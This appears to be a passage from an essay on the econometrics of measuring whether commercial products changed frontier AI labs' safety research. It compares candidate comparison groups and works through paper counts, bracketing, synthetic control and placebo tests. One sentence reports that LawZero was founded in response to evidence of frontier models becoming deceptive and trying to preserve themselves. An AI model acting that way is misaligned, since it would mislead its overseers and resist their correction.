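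Ai2 has found it harder than its commercial rivals to fund work on large models. When Farhadi resigned as chief executive in March 2026, Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The commercial labs' products attracted billions of dollars for such work, while Ai2 had to consider whether the work was a sensible use of charitable money. Ai2's main funder is also replacing general annual support with funding for individual proposals, and people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that it would probably favour practical applications over building open models.

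Comparing Ai2 with the labs could therefore overstate how much products helped safety research. If commercial competition made it harder for Ai2 to train models and keep staff, any resulting fall in its safety output is partly an effect of products, and the formula adds that fall to the labs' apparent gain. Ai2's staff departures in 2026 increase this bias, but they don't affect a study that ends in 2025. In the earlier years the bias may run the other way, because ChatGPT brought people like Lambert to Ai2 and gave them a subject to work on.

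Money from technology companies complicates the comparison less than one might expect. Ai2 is part of a five-year, $152 million project funded by the NSF and Nvidia, but the project builds open models for science. Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google was giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits. That money pays for climate research, so it should hardly change a count of safety papers. It would matter more when measuring the share of Ai2's papers that are about safety, which falls if the institute publishes more about the climate.

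Mila, an AI institute in Quebec founded by Yoshua Bengio, is older than all three frontier labs, but it operates more like a group of university departments than a company. The conference classification lists Mila as leading 46 safety papers, but this isn't really comparable with DeepMind's 42, because Mila's count includes some papers that its members had only co-authored or supervised. A company's count includes only papers that its researchers led.

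LawZero, a safety nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, may also make Mila's count harder to interpret. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero developed inside Mila, and many of its researchers have ties to Mila. If these researchers stop publishing under Mila's name, Mila's safety output will seem to fall even though they are doing the same work.

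LawZero began too late to serve as a comparison group. It also exists because of the labs, since Bengio started it in response to evidence that frontier models were becoming deceptive and trying to preserve themselves. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, but that money can't explain papers published before the announcement.

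LawZero is more useful as an example of what a lab without products chooses to study. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical argument for an AI that estimates what is true without pursuing goals. Training would reward the system for explanations that account for the evidence, not for what its answers cause people to do. This approach redesigns how AI systems learn. Only two of the 80 papers in the study by Delaney and colleagues were research of this kind from the labs. But Bengio created LawZero specifically to pursue an alternative, so its choice of topic doesn't show that OpenAI would have done the same without customers.

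EleutherAI has a similar problem with timing. Volunteers started it in 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, to reproduce that model and build language models that anyone could study. It therefore has no output from before the API. It currently has five safety staff, according to the headcounts.

### Safe Superintelligence and the government institutes

Safe Superintelligence is a company with expensive computers and former frontier-lab researchers, but no product. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By this description, it closely resembles what OpenAI might have been without ChatGPT.

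A company founded in 2024 has no research from before 2022 to compare with its later work, and this one published hardly any in its early years. Its investors presumably expect an eventual return, so it isn't free of commercial motives either. Still, it shows that a lab can keep its research private without having a product to protect, which is evidence against critics who attribute all secrecy to products. If OpenAI had never sold anything, it might have published less than it does now.

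Government institutes are even less suitable as comparison groups. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, largely in response to the systems the labs had released, and testing those systems is a large part of the institutes' work. If the labs had sold no products, the institutes might not exist, so almost all of their output could be a spillover from those products.

Political changes with no parallel at the commercial labs have also affected government AI safety institutes. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that its director, Chris Fall, had left. If the center produced less after that, the drop would be a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without customers.

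### Using imperfect groups to set limits

These objections rule out several groups, but the others may still be useful. Even a biased comparison can put a bound on the effect if the direction of the bias is known. Mealli and Viviens show that the true effect on the treated group is at least as large as the estimate when spillovers raise the comparison group's output, and at most as large when spillovers lower it.

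For universities before 2026, the spillovers were probably positive overall. Universities are large, and although the labs hired some of their researchers, far more gained a new subject or model to study. If the spillovers were positive, an estimate based on universities is a lower bound on the labs' gain, provided that parallel trends also holds.

A negative estimate is much less informative than a positive one. Suppose the labs appear to have lost 20% relative to universities. If products raised university output by 25%, the true effect on the labs is zero, since $0.80 \times 1.25 = 1$. If the spillover was any larger, the true effect is a gain. University output grew so much after ChatGPT that a spillover of 25% is easy to believe. For an apparent gain of 20% to reflect no true effect, products would have had to reduce university output by 17%, which is hard to reconcile with that growth.

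If the labs outgrew universities, that would therefore be good evidence that products increased the labs' safety output, but falling behind universities would not be good evidence that products reduced it.

Mealli and Viviens describe another assumption that could determine the sign of the effect in both cases, which is that products affected the labs more than they affected the comparison group. Their example is a new mine whose pollution harms people nearby more than people further away. The difference in health between the two groups then has the same sign as the mine's effect.

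ChatGPT may have changed academic research more than it changed research at the labs selling products, which would bias a comparison between the two. If products raised the labs' safety output by 10% and the universities' by 100%, the estimated ratio would be 1.10/2.00, or 0.55, and the labs' 10% gain would look like a 45% loss.

Using two comparison groups can put a lower and an upper limit on an effect, which econometricians call *bracketing*. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* gives an example in which the state of the economy affects one comparison industry more than the industry under study and another less. In a boom, one would expect the first to grow faster than the industry under study would have grown without the treatment, and the second to grow more slowly. The true effect then lies between the two estimates.

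*Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2019) developed bracketing to study a handgun law in Missouri, using one comparison group with higher levels of the outcome and one with lower levels. *A Negative Correlation Strategy for Bracketing in Difference-in-Differences* (Ye, Keele and colleagues, 2020) showed that the treated group's change without treatment only has to lie between the changes in the two comparison groups, whatever the groups' outcome levels. This is a weaker requirement than parallel trends, under which all three changes would be equal.

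The method in these two papers was not designed for comparison groups that the treatment affects, but the arithmetic still works if, with spillovers included, one group grew more and the other less than the labs would have grown without products. Suppose a lab's safety output triples, while output grows by a factor of 2.5 at universities and 2 at non-commercial labs. If the lab's output would have grown by a factor between 2 and 2.5 without products, the true effect lies between $3/2.5$ and $3/2$, a gain of 20% to 50%. If the universities' output had grown by a factor of 4, the range would run from a loss of 25% to a gain of 50%, so even the sign would be uncertain.

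It is hard to find a comparison group whose safety research grew more slowly than the labs' would have without products. Universities, nonprofits and Ai2 all gained people and subjects to study from the labs' products before 2026, so estimates based on them may all be too low. If so, the true effect doesn't necessarily lie between them, and the highest estimate is only the best lower bound.

The field's own earlier trend could substitute for the missing slow group. Safety papers at the three conferences grew 36% a year from 2020 to 2022. At that rate, they would have grown by a factor of 2.5 between 2022 and 2025, but they grew by a factor of 15.5. Without products, a lab's safety papers would probably have grown by a factor between these two, because more capable models would have caused some acceleration anyway. If the lab's safety papers actually increased sixfold, the effect of products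 lies somewhere between a loss of 61% and a gain of 139%. This range quite likely contains the true effect, but it is too wide for choosing between the competing views.

Better data could narrow it. An analyst could restrict both groups to the same topics and exclude papers with lab co-authors, which should bring the fast side closer to the labs. They could also build a weighted mixture of groups that tracked the labs before 2020, like the "synthetic" version of mathematics described earlier. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that this can make the bias worse than in ordinary difference-in-differences if most of the weight falls on groups that the treatment affected. Dropping those groups helps, but they are often the ones that most resembled the treated group. The paper's proposed method can sometimes work even when every group is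 affected, but it then requires stronger assumptions about how the spillovers work.

We therefore can't precisely separate the effect of selling products from the growth of the whole field, but we can put limits on its size. Academics who were publishing safety research by 2019 are the best available main comparison group, and Ai2 is worth using as a second one. The judgements below about earlier trends are tentative because there were so few safety papers at the time.

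| Group | Published before 2020? | Followed the labs' earlier trend? | Same later shocks? | Influence of the labs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers active by 2019 | Yes | Unknown; few papers | Partly; later access to new models | Moderate, mostly through models and public interest | Best main comparison; probably gives a lower bound |
| Safety nonprofits | Very few | Too little data | Partly; dependent on grants | Strong at those that test frontier models | Too young and too small |
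| Ai2 | Yes | Unknown | Partly; couldn't match commercial spending | Moderate before 2026, strong afterwards | Useful second comparison up to 2025 |
| Mila | Yes | Unknown | Much like universities | Moderate | Include with universities |
| EleutherAI | No | No earlier data | Partly | Strong; began as a response to GPT-3 | Unsuitable |
| LawZero | No | No earlier data | Began after most of them | Strong; began as a response to frontier models | Unsuitable, except as an example of topic choice |
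| Safe Superintelligence | No | No earlier data | Began after most of them | Strong; founder came from OpenAI | Unsuitable; hardly publishes |
| Government institutes | No | No earlier data | No; exposed to political changes | Very strong; they test the labs' models | Unsuitable |

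## An estimate worked through with published counts

If universities are the best comparison group, the next step is to count the safety papers that they and the labs published each year and subtract the universities' change from the labs' change. Nobody seems to have published those counts, but yearly counts exist for AI papers in general, divided between universities and companies. They can't show how products affected safety research, but they show how much a difference-in-differences estimate can vary with equally reasonable choices about the same data.

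### How Maganur and Kejriwal sorted the papers

The counts come from Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, which covers papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal looked up the authors' institutions in OpenAlex, or in the web version of the paper if OpenAlex didn't have them. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed (at least one institution of each kind) or unknown. Government laboratories counted as academic. If the model recognized no institution, it tried again with the authors' email addresses. In a hand check of 100 papers, the second attempt raised the model's accuracy from 87% to 93%.

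| Year | Academic only | Industry only | Mixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 |
| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 |
| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 |

About 30% of the papers were unknown in each year up to 2024, and 37% in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of the unknown papers from each year by hand, then redistributed all of that year's unknown papers in the proportions they found. Their published totals imply the following results for the hand check.

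| Year | Academic, out of 50 | Industry, out of 50 | Mixed, out of 50 | Academic total after redistribution | Industry total after redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 8,056 | 1,131 |
| 2022 | 36 | 5 | 9 | 9,553 | 1,266 |
| 2023 | 41 | 3 | 6 | 14,885 | 1,592 |
| 2024 | 33 | 7 | 10 | 21,442 | 3,263 |
| 2025 | 31 | 4 | 15 | 28,541 | 3,911 |

### A first estimate

Let companies be the affected group and universities the comparison group, with 2022 as the "before" year and 2024 as the "after" year. Academic-only papers grew from 6,358 to 15,027, a factor of 2.36, and industry-only papers grew from 822 to 1,902, a factor of 2.31. Comparing the two in proportions means subtracting logarithms:

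$$\ln\frac{1902}{822} - \ln\frac{15027}{6358} = 0.839 - 0.860 = -0.021.$$

A small difference in logarithms is nearly the same as a percentage difference. If companies' output had grown at the same rate as universities', they would have published 1,943 papers in 2024. They published 1,902, which is 2% fewer. Taken at face value, this suggests that little affected companies that didn't also affect universities.

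This estimate leaves out the unknown and mixed papers, and it relies on parallel trends.

### Redistributing the unknown papers

Leaving out the unknown papers does no harm if the model's success at recognizing each kind of paper stayed the same. According to the hand check, it didn't. The model recognized about 65% of industry papers in 2022 but only 58% in 2024, while its success with academic papers rose from 67% to 70%. The labelled papers would then understate how fast industry grew. After redistribution, academic papers grow by a factor of 2.24 and industry papers by a factor of 2.58:

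$$\ln\frac{3263}{1266} - \ln\frac{21442}{9553} = 0.947 - 0.808 = +0.138.$$

Companies now appear to have published 15% more than they would have at the universities' rate, instead of 2% less.

The change of sign depends on a few papers. Of the 50 unknown papers inspected for each year, 5 were from industry in 2022 and 7 in 2024. There were 9,720 unknown papers in 2024, so each one inspected represents about 194. If two of the 7 had been academic, the estimate would have been −0.01.

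Samples of 50 papers are too small for this purpose. Sampling error gives the estimate of +0.138 a standard error of about 0.23, so the data are compatible with anything from 27% fewer industry papers to 82% more. The number of industry papers found each year (5, 5, 3, 7 and 4) varies no more than expected if the true share never changed. It therefore seems better to combine all 250 inspected papers and apply the same shares to every year, which again gives −0.02.

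Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that redistribution leaves the relative growth patterns much the same. That is fair for academic papers, but redistribution raises industry's growth between 2023 and 2024 from 56% to 105%. They also warn that the redistributed figures are approximations.

### Allowing for the earlier trend

The parallel trends assumption is also doubtful. Between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect on publications, academic-only papers grew by 21% and industry-only papers by 13%. In logarithms, industry was falling behind by 0.073 a year. If it had continued to do so for two more years, it would have been 0.146 behind by 2024. It was only 0.021 behind, so relative to this projection it gained:

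$$-0.021 - 2 \times (-0.073) = +0.125.$$

That is an increase of about 13%, from the same labelled papers that gave a decrease of 2%. Making both adjustments, and measuring the earlier trend after redistribution too, gives +0.25, or an increase of 29%.

Projecting the trend assumes that the difference between 2021 and 2022 would have lasted, while ignoring it assumes that the difference would have disappeared just when the "after" period began. There is little evidence for either, because two years of data give only one earlier change, and industry's part of it was 93 papers. If papers arrive independently and at random, the difference of 0.073 has a standard error of 0.05, so it may be due to chance. Projecting it over two years magnifies any error, raising the standard error of the final estimate from 0.04 to 0.14.

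A very small difference in trends would be enough to change the conclusion. The estimated effect is zero if companies would have grown more slowly than universities by 0.011 a year, and positive if the difference would have been any larger. The measured gap was seven times the 0.011 threshold.

### Mixed papers and the choice of years

The calculations so far use only papers written entirely by companies or entirely by universities. This leaves out most company research, since in 2024 there were more than three mixed papers for every industry-only paper. An analyst could instead count mixed papers as industry, because a company took part, or give half of each paper to each side, a rough version of a fractional count. Maganur and Kejriwal split mixed-paper authors equally in another part of their study.

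The end year is a choice too. The table shows what happens to the estimate, in logarithms, when one choice changes at a time.

| Calculation | Labelled papers only | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison, 2022 to 2024 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| With the earlier trend projected forward | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| With mixed papers split equally | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| With mixed papers counted as industry | −0.13 | −0.01 |
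| Ending in 2023 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Ending in 2025 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Six of the twelve estimates are positive and six are negative, ranging from a loss of 19% to a gain of 29%. The two largest differences between the columns are in the rows that end in 2023 and 2024, and both reflect the hand check, which found 3 industry papers in 2023 and 7 in 2024. The 2025 figures include December data that are clearly incomplete, since only 12 of more than 3,000 papers that month carried the label "mixed".

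These numbers do not measure the effect of products on safety research, because they cover all AI papers, of which safety is a small part, and all companies, most of which are not frontier labs. The companies also did not start selling AI at the end of 2022, and ChatGPT changed what universities published too. The exercise shows only that data like these could not reveal a real effect of 10% or 20% in either direction.

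### What the calculation needs for safety papers

To run the same calculation on safety papers, an analyst would need yearly counts for every institution, using one definition of safety and starting well before OpenAI opened its API in June 2020. The data would have to list every author's institution so that the analyst could count joint papers in more than one way. The analyst would also have to check more papers by hand. If the unknown papers were as common as in this example, reducing the standard error from that source to 0.05 would require checking about 1,100 papers a year instead of 50.

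The conference classification described earlier comes closest to meeting these needs, but the lab totals in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* each cover all of 2019 to 2026. ETO likewise gives one figure per company for 2019–2024. These totals can't be split into before and after periods, so neither source's published figures support an estimate.

The data behind the conference classification is public, so it should be possible to count the labs' papers by year. But the early counts would be very small. If the three labs' share of safety papers was about a tenth in 2022, as it was over the whole period, they had about 5 of that year's 48. At the same share, they would have about 11 papers from 2019 to 2022, compared with about 120 from 2023 to 2025. Even if papers arrived independently, chance would leave the labs' growth relative to everyone else uncertain by almost a factor of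 two in either direction. The labs' early share may have been higher than a tenth, but all institutions together published only 114 safety papers in those four years, so a higher share wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much.

### Why ordinary standard errors mislead with three labs

The assumption that papers arrive independently is too optimistic, because dozens may disappear together if a lab closes a team or tightens its rules on publishing. The uncertainty therefore depends on the number of labs, and there are only three. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) survey methods for this situation in *Inference with few treated units* and warn that standard methods may be unreliable when a treatment affects only one or a few units, even if the total sample is large.

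Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to products, each institution's growth varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms. If these variations are independent, a comparison of three labs with $n$ universities has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{3} + \frac{0.5^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 0.35 with six universities and still 0.29 with 600, because adding universities reduces only the second term. Even with 600, products would have to raise the labs' output by about 76% before the estimate would normally count as different from zero.

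In practice, the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the data. If the three labs outgrew universities by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the average would be 0.4, with a standard error of 0.17. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, from 0.06 to 0.74, and so excludes zero. But three values give only a rough estimate of how much labs vary. The correct multiplier for so few is 4.30, which widens the interval, which now runs from −0.35 to 1.15. The same data are then consistent with anything from a loss of 29% to output more than three times as high.

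Researchers often use *clustered* standard errors, which allow all the papers from one institution to vary together. These also fail when there are very few labs, because the formula estimates the noise in the affected group from how far its members depart from their own average. With a single lab, that departure is always zero, so the formula attributes none of the lab's growth to chance and produces a standard error that is much too small.

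The three labs may amount to fewer than three independent cases. They hire from the same pool of people and respond to each other's releases, so a single event can affect all three at once.

### Placebo rankings

A *placebo test* repeats a calculation where there should be no effect. To test the estimate for one lab, an analyst could treat each university in turn as if it were the lab, compare it with the other universities, and see where the real lab's estimate ranks among the results. If it falls in the middle, the estimate is no reason to think that products had an effect.

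The ranking also gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if products had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. With one lab and the six universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, the lab would come top one time in seven if products had no effect and all seven institutions were equally likely to do so. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14, even if the lab's output grew a hundredfold. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 universities.

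Testing the three labs together can solve this only if any three of the nine institutions were equally likely to have the highest growth rates. There are 84 ways to choose three institutions out of nine, so under that assumption the p-value would be 1/84, or 0.012, if the labs took the top three places. But if a single event other than their products raised growth at all three labs, they would take those places much more often than one time in 84.

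Differences in size also bias placebo rankings, because growth is far more erratic at a lab that publishes five safety papers a year than at a university that publishes fifty. If the lab's growth varies three times as much as that of each of the six universities, the lab will rank first by chance about a third of the time, instead of a seventh. An analyst could reduce this bias by choosing placebos from small university groups whose early output matches the labs'.

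### Synthetic control

When no single comparison group followed the same earlier trend as the affected group, an analyst can use a weighted average of several groups instead. The *synthetic control* method chooses weights that make this average match the affected group's earlier years, then keeps those weights fixed for later years. Here is an example with invented yearly counts of safety papers.

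| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 4 | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| University A | 4 | 7 | 10 | 30 |
| University B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Three-quarters of A plus one-quarter of B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 25 |

The weighted average of universities A and B matches the lab exactly for three years and then reaches 25 papers. Neither university resembles the lab on its own, since A grew too fast and B shrank. The estimated effect of products is 5 papers, or 20%.

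A good match is convincing only if it covers many earlier years. With dozens of universities and three years of data, some combination will nearly always fit by chance, so a three-year match is weak evidence that the combination would have stayed close to the lab. There may also be no match. The weights normally can't be negative and must add up to one, so no average of universities can keep up with a lab that was growing faster than all of them.

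### A precedent from 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used a version of this method to study whether the rise of deep learning had helped large companies publish more AI research. The boom began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet surprised most researchers by winning the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. AlexNet had been trained on graphics processors, chips made for video games. Deep learning needs a lot of computing power, which large companies could afford.

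Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They used the 47 other conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without the deep learning boom. They decided against ordinary difference-in-differences because they couldn't confirm parallel trends.

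They estimate that 46 large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. The average over all conferences and years was only 23. The gap was close to zero before 2012, grew slowly at first and reached about 180 papers in 2019. The world's top 50 universities gained about 40 papers per conference, while those ranked 201–300 lost about 14.

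Two placebo tests support the result. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect on the companies' papers when they treated the software engineering conferences as the affected ones. They also found no significant effect when they set the date of the shock to 2009 (p = 0.342). If companies had already been moving into AI for other reasons, the test with the false date should have shown an effect too.

But the estimate depends on how joint papers are counted. Most of the companies' gain came from research with universities. Papers written only by companies increased by about 8 per conference, and those written jointly with universities by about 41. Ahmed and Wahed gave full credit to every group with an author on a paper. When they divided the credit among the authors instead, the technology companies' gain fell from 44 papers to 22. For universities ranked 51–100, a small and uncertain gain of 4 papers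 became a clear loss of 6. Ahmed and Wahed describe the new estimates for companies and leading universities as slightly lower, but the estimate for companies fell by half. The companies' gain was still large enough to remain under either method.

They also adjusted for the total number of papers at each conference. This makes sense if a conference was growing for unrelated reasons. But deep learning itself attracted people to AI conferences, so conference size is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it may have removed some of the effect.

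The study had several advantages that a study of the labs would lack. AlexNet's victory was a surprise, whereas each lab chose when to start selling. The victory affected ten conferences, and the study had twelve years of earlier data. Ahmed and Wahed dropped one AI conference because it had fewer than six observations from before 2012, the minimum for their version of the method. By that standard, Anthropic's two years before Claude's release are far too few. OpenAI's posts in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* start in 2016, about four years before the API, which is also too few. Quarterly counts would give more observations, but most would be zero or one.

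Only DeepMind has published for long enough, but as part of Google it has no clear date for its turn to products.

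## Comparisons among the labs and inside them

Every outside comparison group differs from the labs and has also been changed by their products. An analyst can partly avoid both problems by comparing the labs with each other, comparing topics within one lab, or following individual researchers as they change jobs.

### Different launch dates

A lab that hasn't launched a product yet can stand in for one that has. OpenAI released ChatGPT 104 days before Anthropic released Claude. During those days both companies worked on language models amid the same public excitement, but only OpenAI had a chatbot open to everyone. With $O$ for OpenAI's safety papers and $A$ for Anthropic's,

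$$\text{effect} = \ln\frac{O_{\text{after}}}{O_{\text{before}}} - \ln\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}},$$

where the "after" period has to end before Claude's release.

Research is much too slow for this comparison. If a study takes a year from first idea to publication, nothing that OpenAI started because of ChatGPT could appear before 30 November 2023, more than eight months after Claude's release. The analyst could instead count papers published between 30 November 2023 and 14 March 2024, which would cover studies begun while only ChatGPT was out. But even if Anthropic began a study on the day of ChatGPT's release, 72% of that year would fall after Anthropic had a product of its own. The analyst would also need to know when each project started, which labs rarely reveal.

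The comparison would also rest on very few papers. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers from the three labs over 31 months, or about three per lab every 104 days. If two labs each average three papers in that time, one will publish at least twice as many as the other about half the time by chance alone.

Starting the comparison when OpenAI's API opened gives a longer window, because DeepMind didn't merge with Google Brain until almost three years later. DeepMind could therefore serve as the comparison long enough for research to be published. But DeepMind already belonged to a company that put AI into its products, and by the earlier rough estimate, the three labs together had only about 11 safety papers at the main conferences from 2019 to 2022.

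Once both labs have products, using one as the comparison for the other can hide the effect completely. Suppose products add two safety papers in a lab's first year of sales and four in its second, and Anthropic starts selling a year after OpenAI. In Anthropic's first year of sales, products raise its output by two papers and OpenAI's by another two, so the difference between the two increases is zero.

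### Product revenue and product staff

Instead of dividing labs into those with and without products, an analyst can ask whether safety output grew more at the labs that became more commercial. The calculation fits a line,

$$\Delta \ln S_i = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta E_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the safety output of lab $i$ and $E_i$ is its *exposure*, meaning its product revenue or the share of its staff who work on products. The constant $\alpha$ absorbs growth common to all the labs, and $\beta$ is the additional growth that goes with each unit of exposure.

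Revenue data are getting better. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document, including accounts, that American companies submit before selling shares to the public. But assigning part of Google's revenue to DeepMind would take a lot of guesswork, because Google's AI reaches customers inside Search and other products.

Staff data are harder to interpret. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's own records. According to a Russian summary of the study, The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, the share of Anthropic's staff in technical departments fell from 61% to 56% in a year. But the number of technical staff roughly doubled, from about 1,400 to 3,000, because the company grew from about 2,300 people in late 2025 to about 5,300 in November 2026, the figure in The Week's *Anthropic*.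 The lower share therefore does not by itself show a turn towards sales. Neither the share nor the number separates research from product work, since technical staff include the engineers who build products.

Headcount may also become a poor measure of where a lab puts its effort. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

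The most likely failure is *reverse causation*, in which safety research raises revenue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. Suppose one lab publishes 50% more safety papers and gains $1 billion in revenue because companies trust it more, while a second lab changes nothing. A line fitted through the two labs would show a 50% increase in safety papers for each additional $1 billion, and an analyst would wrongly credit the revenue with the increase.

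Using the previous year's revenue only partly solves the problem. If a lab has published a lot on safety for years because its founders care about it, last year's revenue already reflects that reputation. It would be better to use an event that changed a lab's sales but had no other connection with its safety research. A lawsuit over an unrelated patent might work if it changed sales enough to measure.

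Even without reverse causation, three labs are too few. A line has two unknowns, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for judging how well it fits. The 95% confidence interval would then extend 12.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate, instead of about two with a large sample.

### Commercially useful topics and the rest

Comparing topics within a lab removes the effect of anything that changed all its safety research equally, such as a larger budget or a general rule against publishing. The analyst divides the growth in commercially useful safety topics by the growth in other safety topics, then divides the result by the same ratio at universities. This is the triple difference described earlier, but with topics sorted by their value to customers instead of by the models needed to study them. The following yearly counts are an invented example.

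| | Before | After | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, useful topics | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Lab, other topics | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Universities, useful topics | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |
| Universities, other topics | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |

Useful topics grew twice as fast as other topics at the lab and 1.5 times as fast at the universities. Dividing the two gives an estimate of $2.0/1.5$, or 1.33, so the lab shifted towards useful topics a third more than the universities did.

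We can't tell from that result whether products increased the lab's safety research. If the lab had gone from 10 to 20 papers on useful topics and stayed at 10 on the others, the ratio would still be 2 and the estimate 1.33, but the lab would have fallen behind the universities by a third on useful topics and by half on the others. The design can therefore test whether products shifted research between topics, but it is a poor test of whether they changed the total amount.

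The estimate also exaggerates the effect of moving staff between topics. Suppose the lab would have published 30 useful papers and 20 others if it had grown at the universities' rates. If it moves a few people and publishes 35 and 15 instead, the total is still 50. But useful papers are 17% above the expected number and the others are 25% below it, so the estimate is 1.17 / 0.75, or 1.56.

If the design fails, the most likely reason is that labs keep useful results secret because competitors would most like to read them. If the lab in the table had completed its 40 useful papers but published only 30, the estimate would be exactly 1, hiding the whole shift. Some topics are also safer to publish than others. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing interpretability research is relatively unproblematic, while some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to get around the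 defences.

This design needs the same long, consistent classification of papers as the earlier test by topic. The analyst should also decide which topics are commercially useful before looking at how fast they grew. Otherwise, the analyst might be tempted to put interpretability in that group because labs published so much of it.

### Researchers who change employers

A fourth design tracks researchers who moved from universities to labs. It compares each person's safety papers before and after the move, then subtracts the change over the same years for similar researchers who stayed at universities. It requires data on each person's publications and employer by year.

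This comparison measures the effect of working at a lab rather than the effect of the lab's products. A move to OpenAI might have reduced someone's publications even in 2018. To isolate the effect of products, an analyst would need to compare people who joined before the lab sold anything with people who joined afterwards. If the earlier group lost one paper a year relative to researchers who stayed at universities, and the later group lost two, products would account for the additional lost paper. But very few safety researchers moved to labs in the earlier period.

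The main problem is that movers are not a random sample, because labs choose whom to hire and researchers choose whether to accept. Suppose someone who normally publishes three papers a year publishes six, gets an offer from a lab because of it, and then goes back to three. Comparing the year before the move with the year after would show output falling by half, even though the move had no effect.

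People also change roles when they move. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team studying the stakes of very powerful AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character and its constitution. If he writes fewer papers in that job, a count of papers will show a loss, even though he took it to work on how a model behaves.

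### How patenting changed academic research

Economists met all these problems when they asked whether patents had distracted university scientists from public research. Critics feared that patenting would take time away from research and make scientists more secretive. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, followed 3,862 American life scientists between 1968 and 1999, of whom 473 applied for at least one patent.

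The scientists who patented already published more than their colleagues, and they tended to apply for a first patent just after a productive year. With earlier publications held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous year's papers raised the probability of a first application by about 20%. The two groups were therefore not on parallel paths beforehand, and an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison would measure the patenting scientists against an unusually high baseline.

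Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the scientists. They estimated each scientist's chance of patenting from past publications, research subject, employer and other records, and gave more weight to those whose outcome was less likely. In the simplest version, someone who patented despite a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, and someone who didn't patent despite an even chance counts twice. In the weighted data, a recent run of papers no longer predicts who patents. The estimates below cover the years after a scientist's first patent application.

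| Method | Effect on papers per year |
|---|---|
| Patenters compared with others, adjusted for field, experience and employer | +48.3% |
| Same comparison, weighted for the chance of patenting | +26.5% |
| Each scientist compared with their own average | +21.5% |

Weighting removes nearly half of the apparent gain in the plain comparison. Azoulay and colleagues treat the lowest figure as a lower bound, because it starts from the productive years before the patent, and the weighted figure as an upper bound, because good scientists probably have advantages that the records don't show. If both arguments are right, patenting increased publications by 21.5% to 26.5%.

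Research topics also changed. The share of papers with an industry co-author rose by 29.4%. To measure commercial interest more directly, the study scored the words in each title by how often scientists who had already applied for patents used them, compared with scientists who hadn't. This *patentability* score rose by 8.8%. Journal quality hardly changed. Patenting therefore seems to have both increased and redirected these scientists' research, so critics and defenders of commercialization can each be partly right.

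An analyst could apply the title score to safety papers, for instance by weighting words by how often they appear in the labs' product announcements. That would replace some of the judgement in sorting topics by hand. The word list would have to come from earlier announcements, just as the patent study took its weights from the year before. Otherwise, a change in the labs' marketing would look like a change in research.

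The positive effect on professors' publications is a poor guide to the labs, though. American law lets an inventor publish a discovery and apply for the patent up to a year later, so a professor can do both, but a lab that relies on secrecy loses its advantage when it publishes. The professors also kept their university jobs, where promotion depends on papers.

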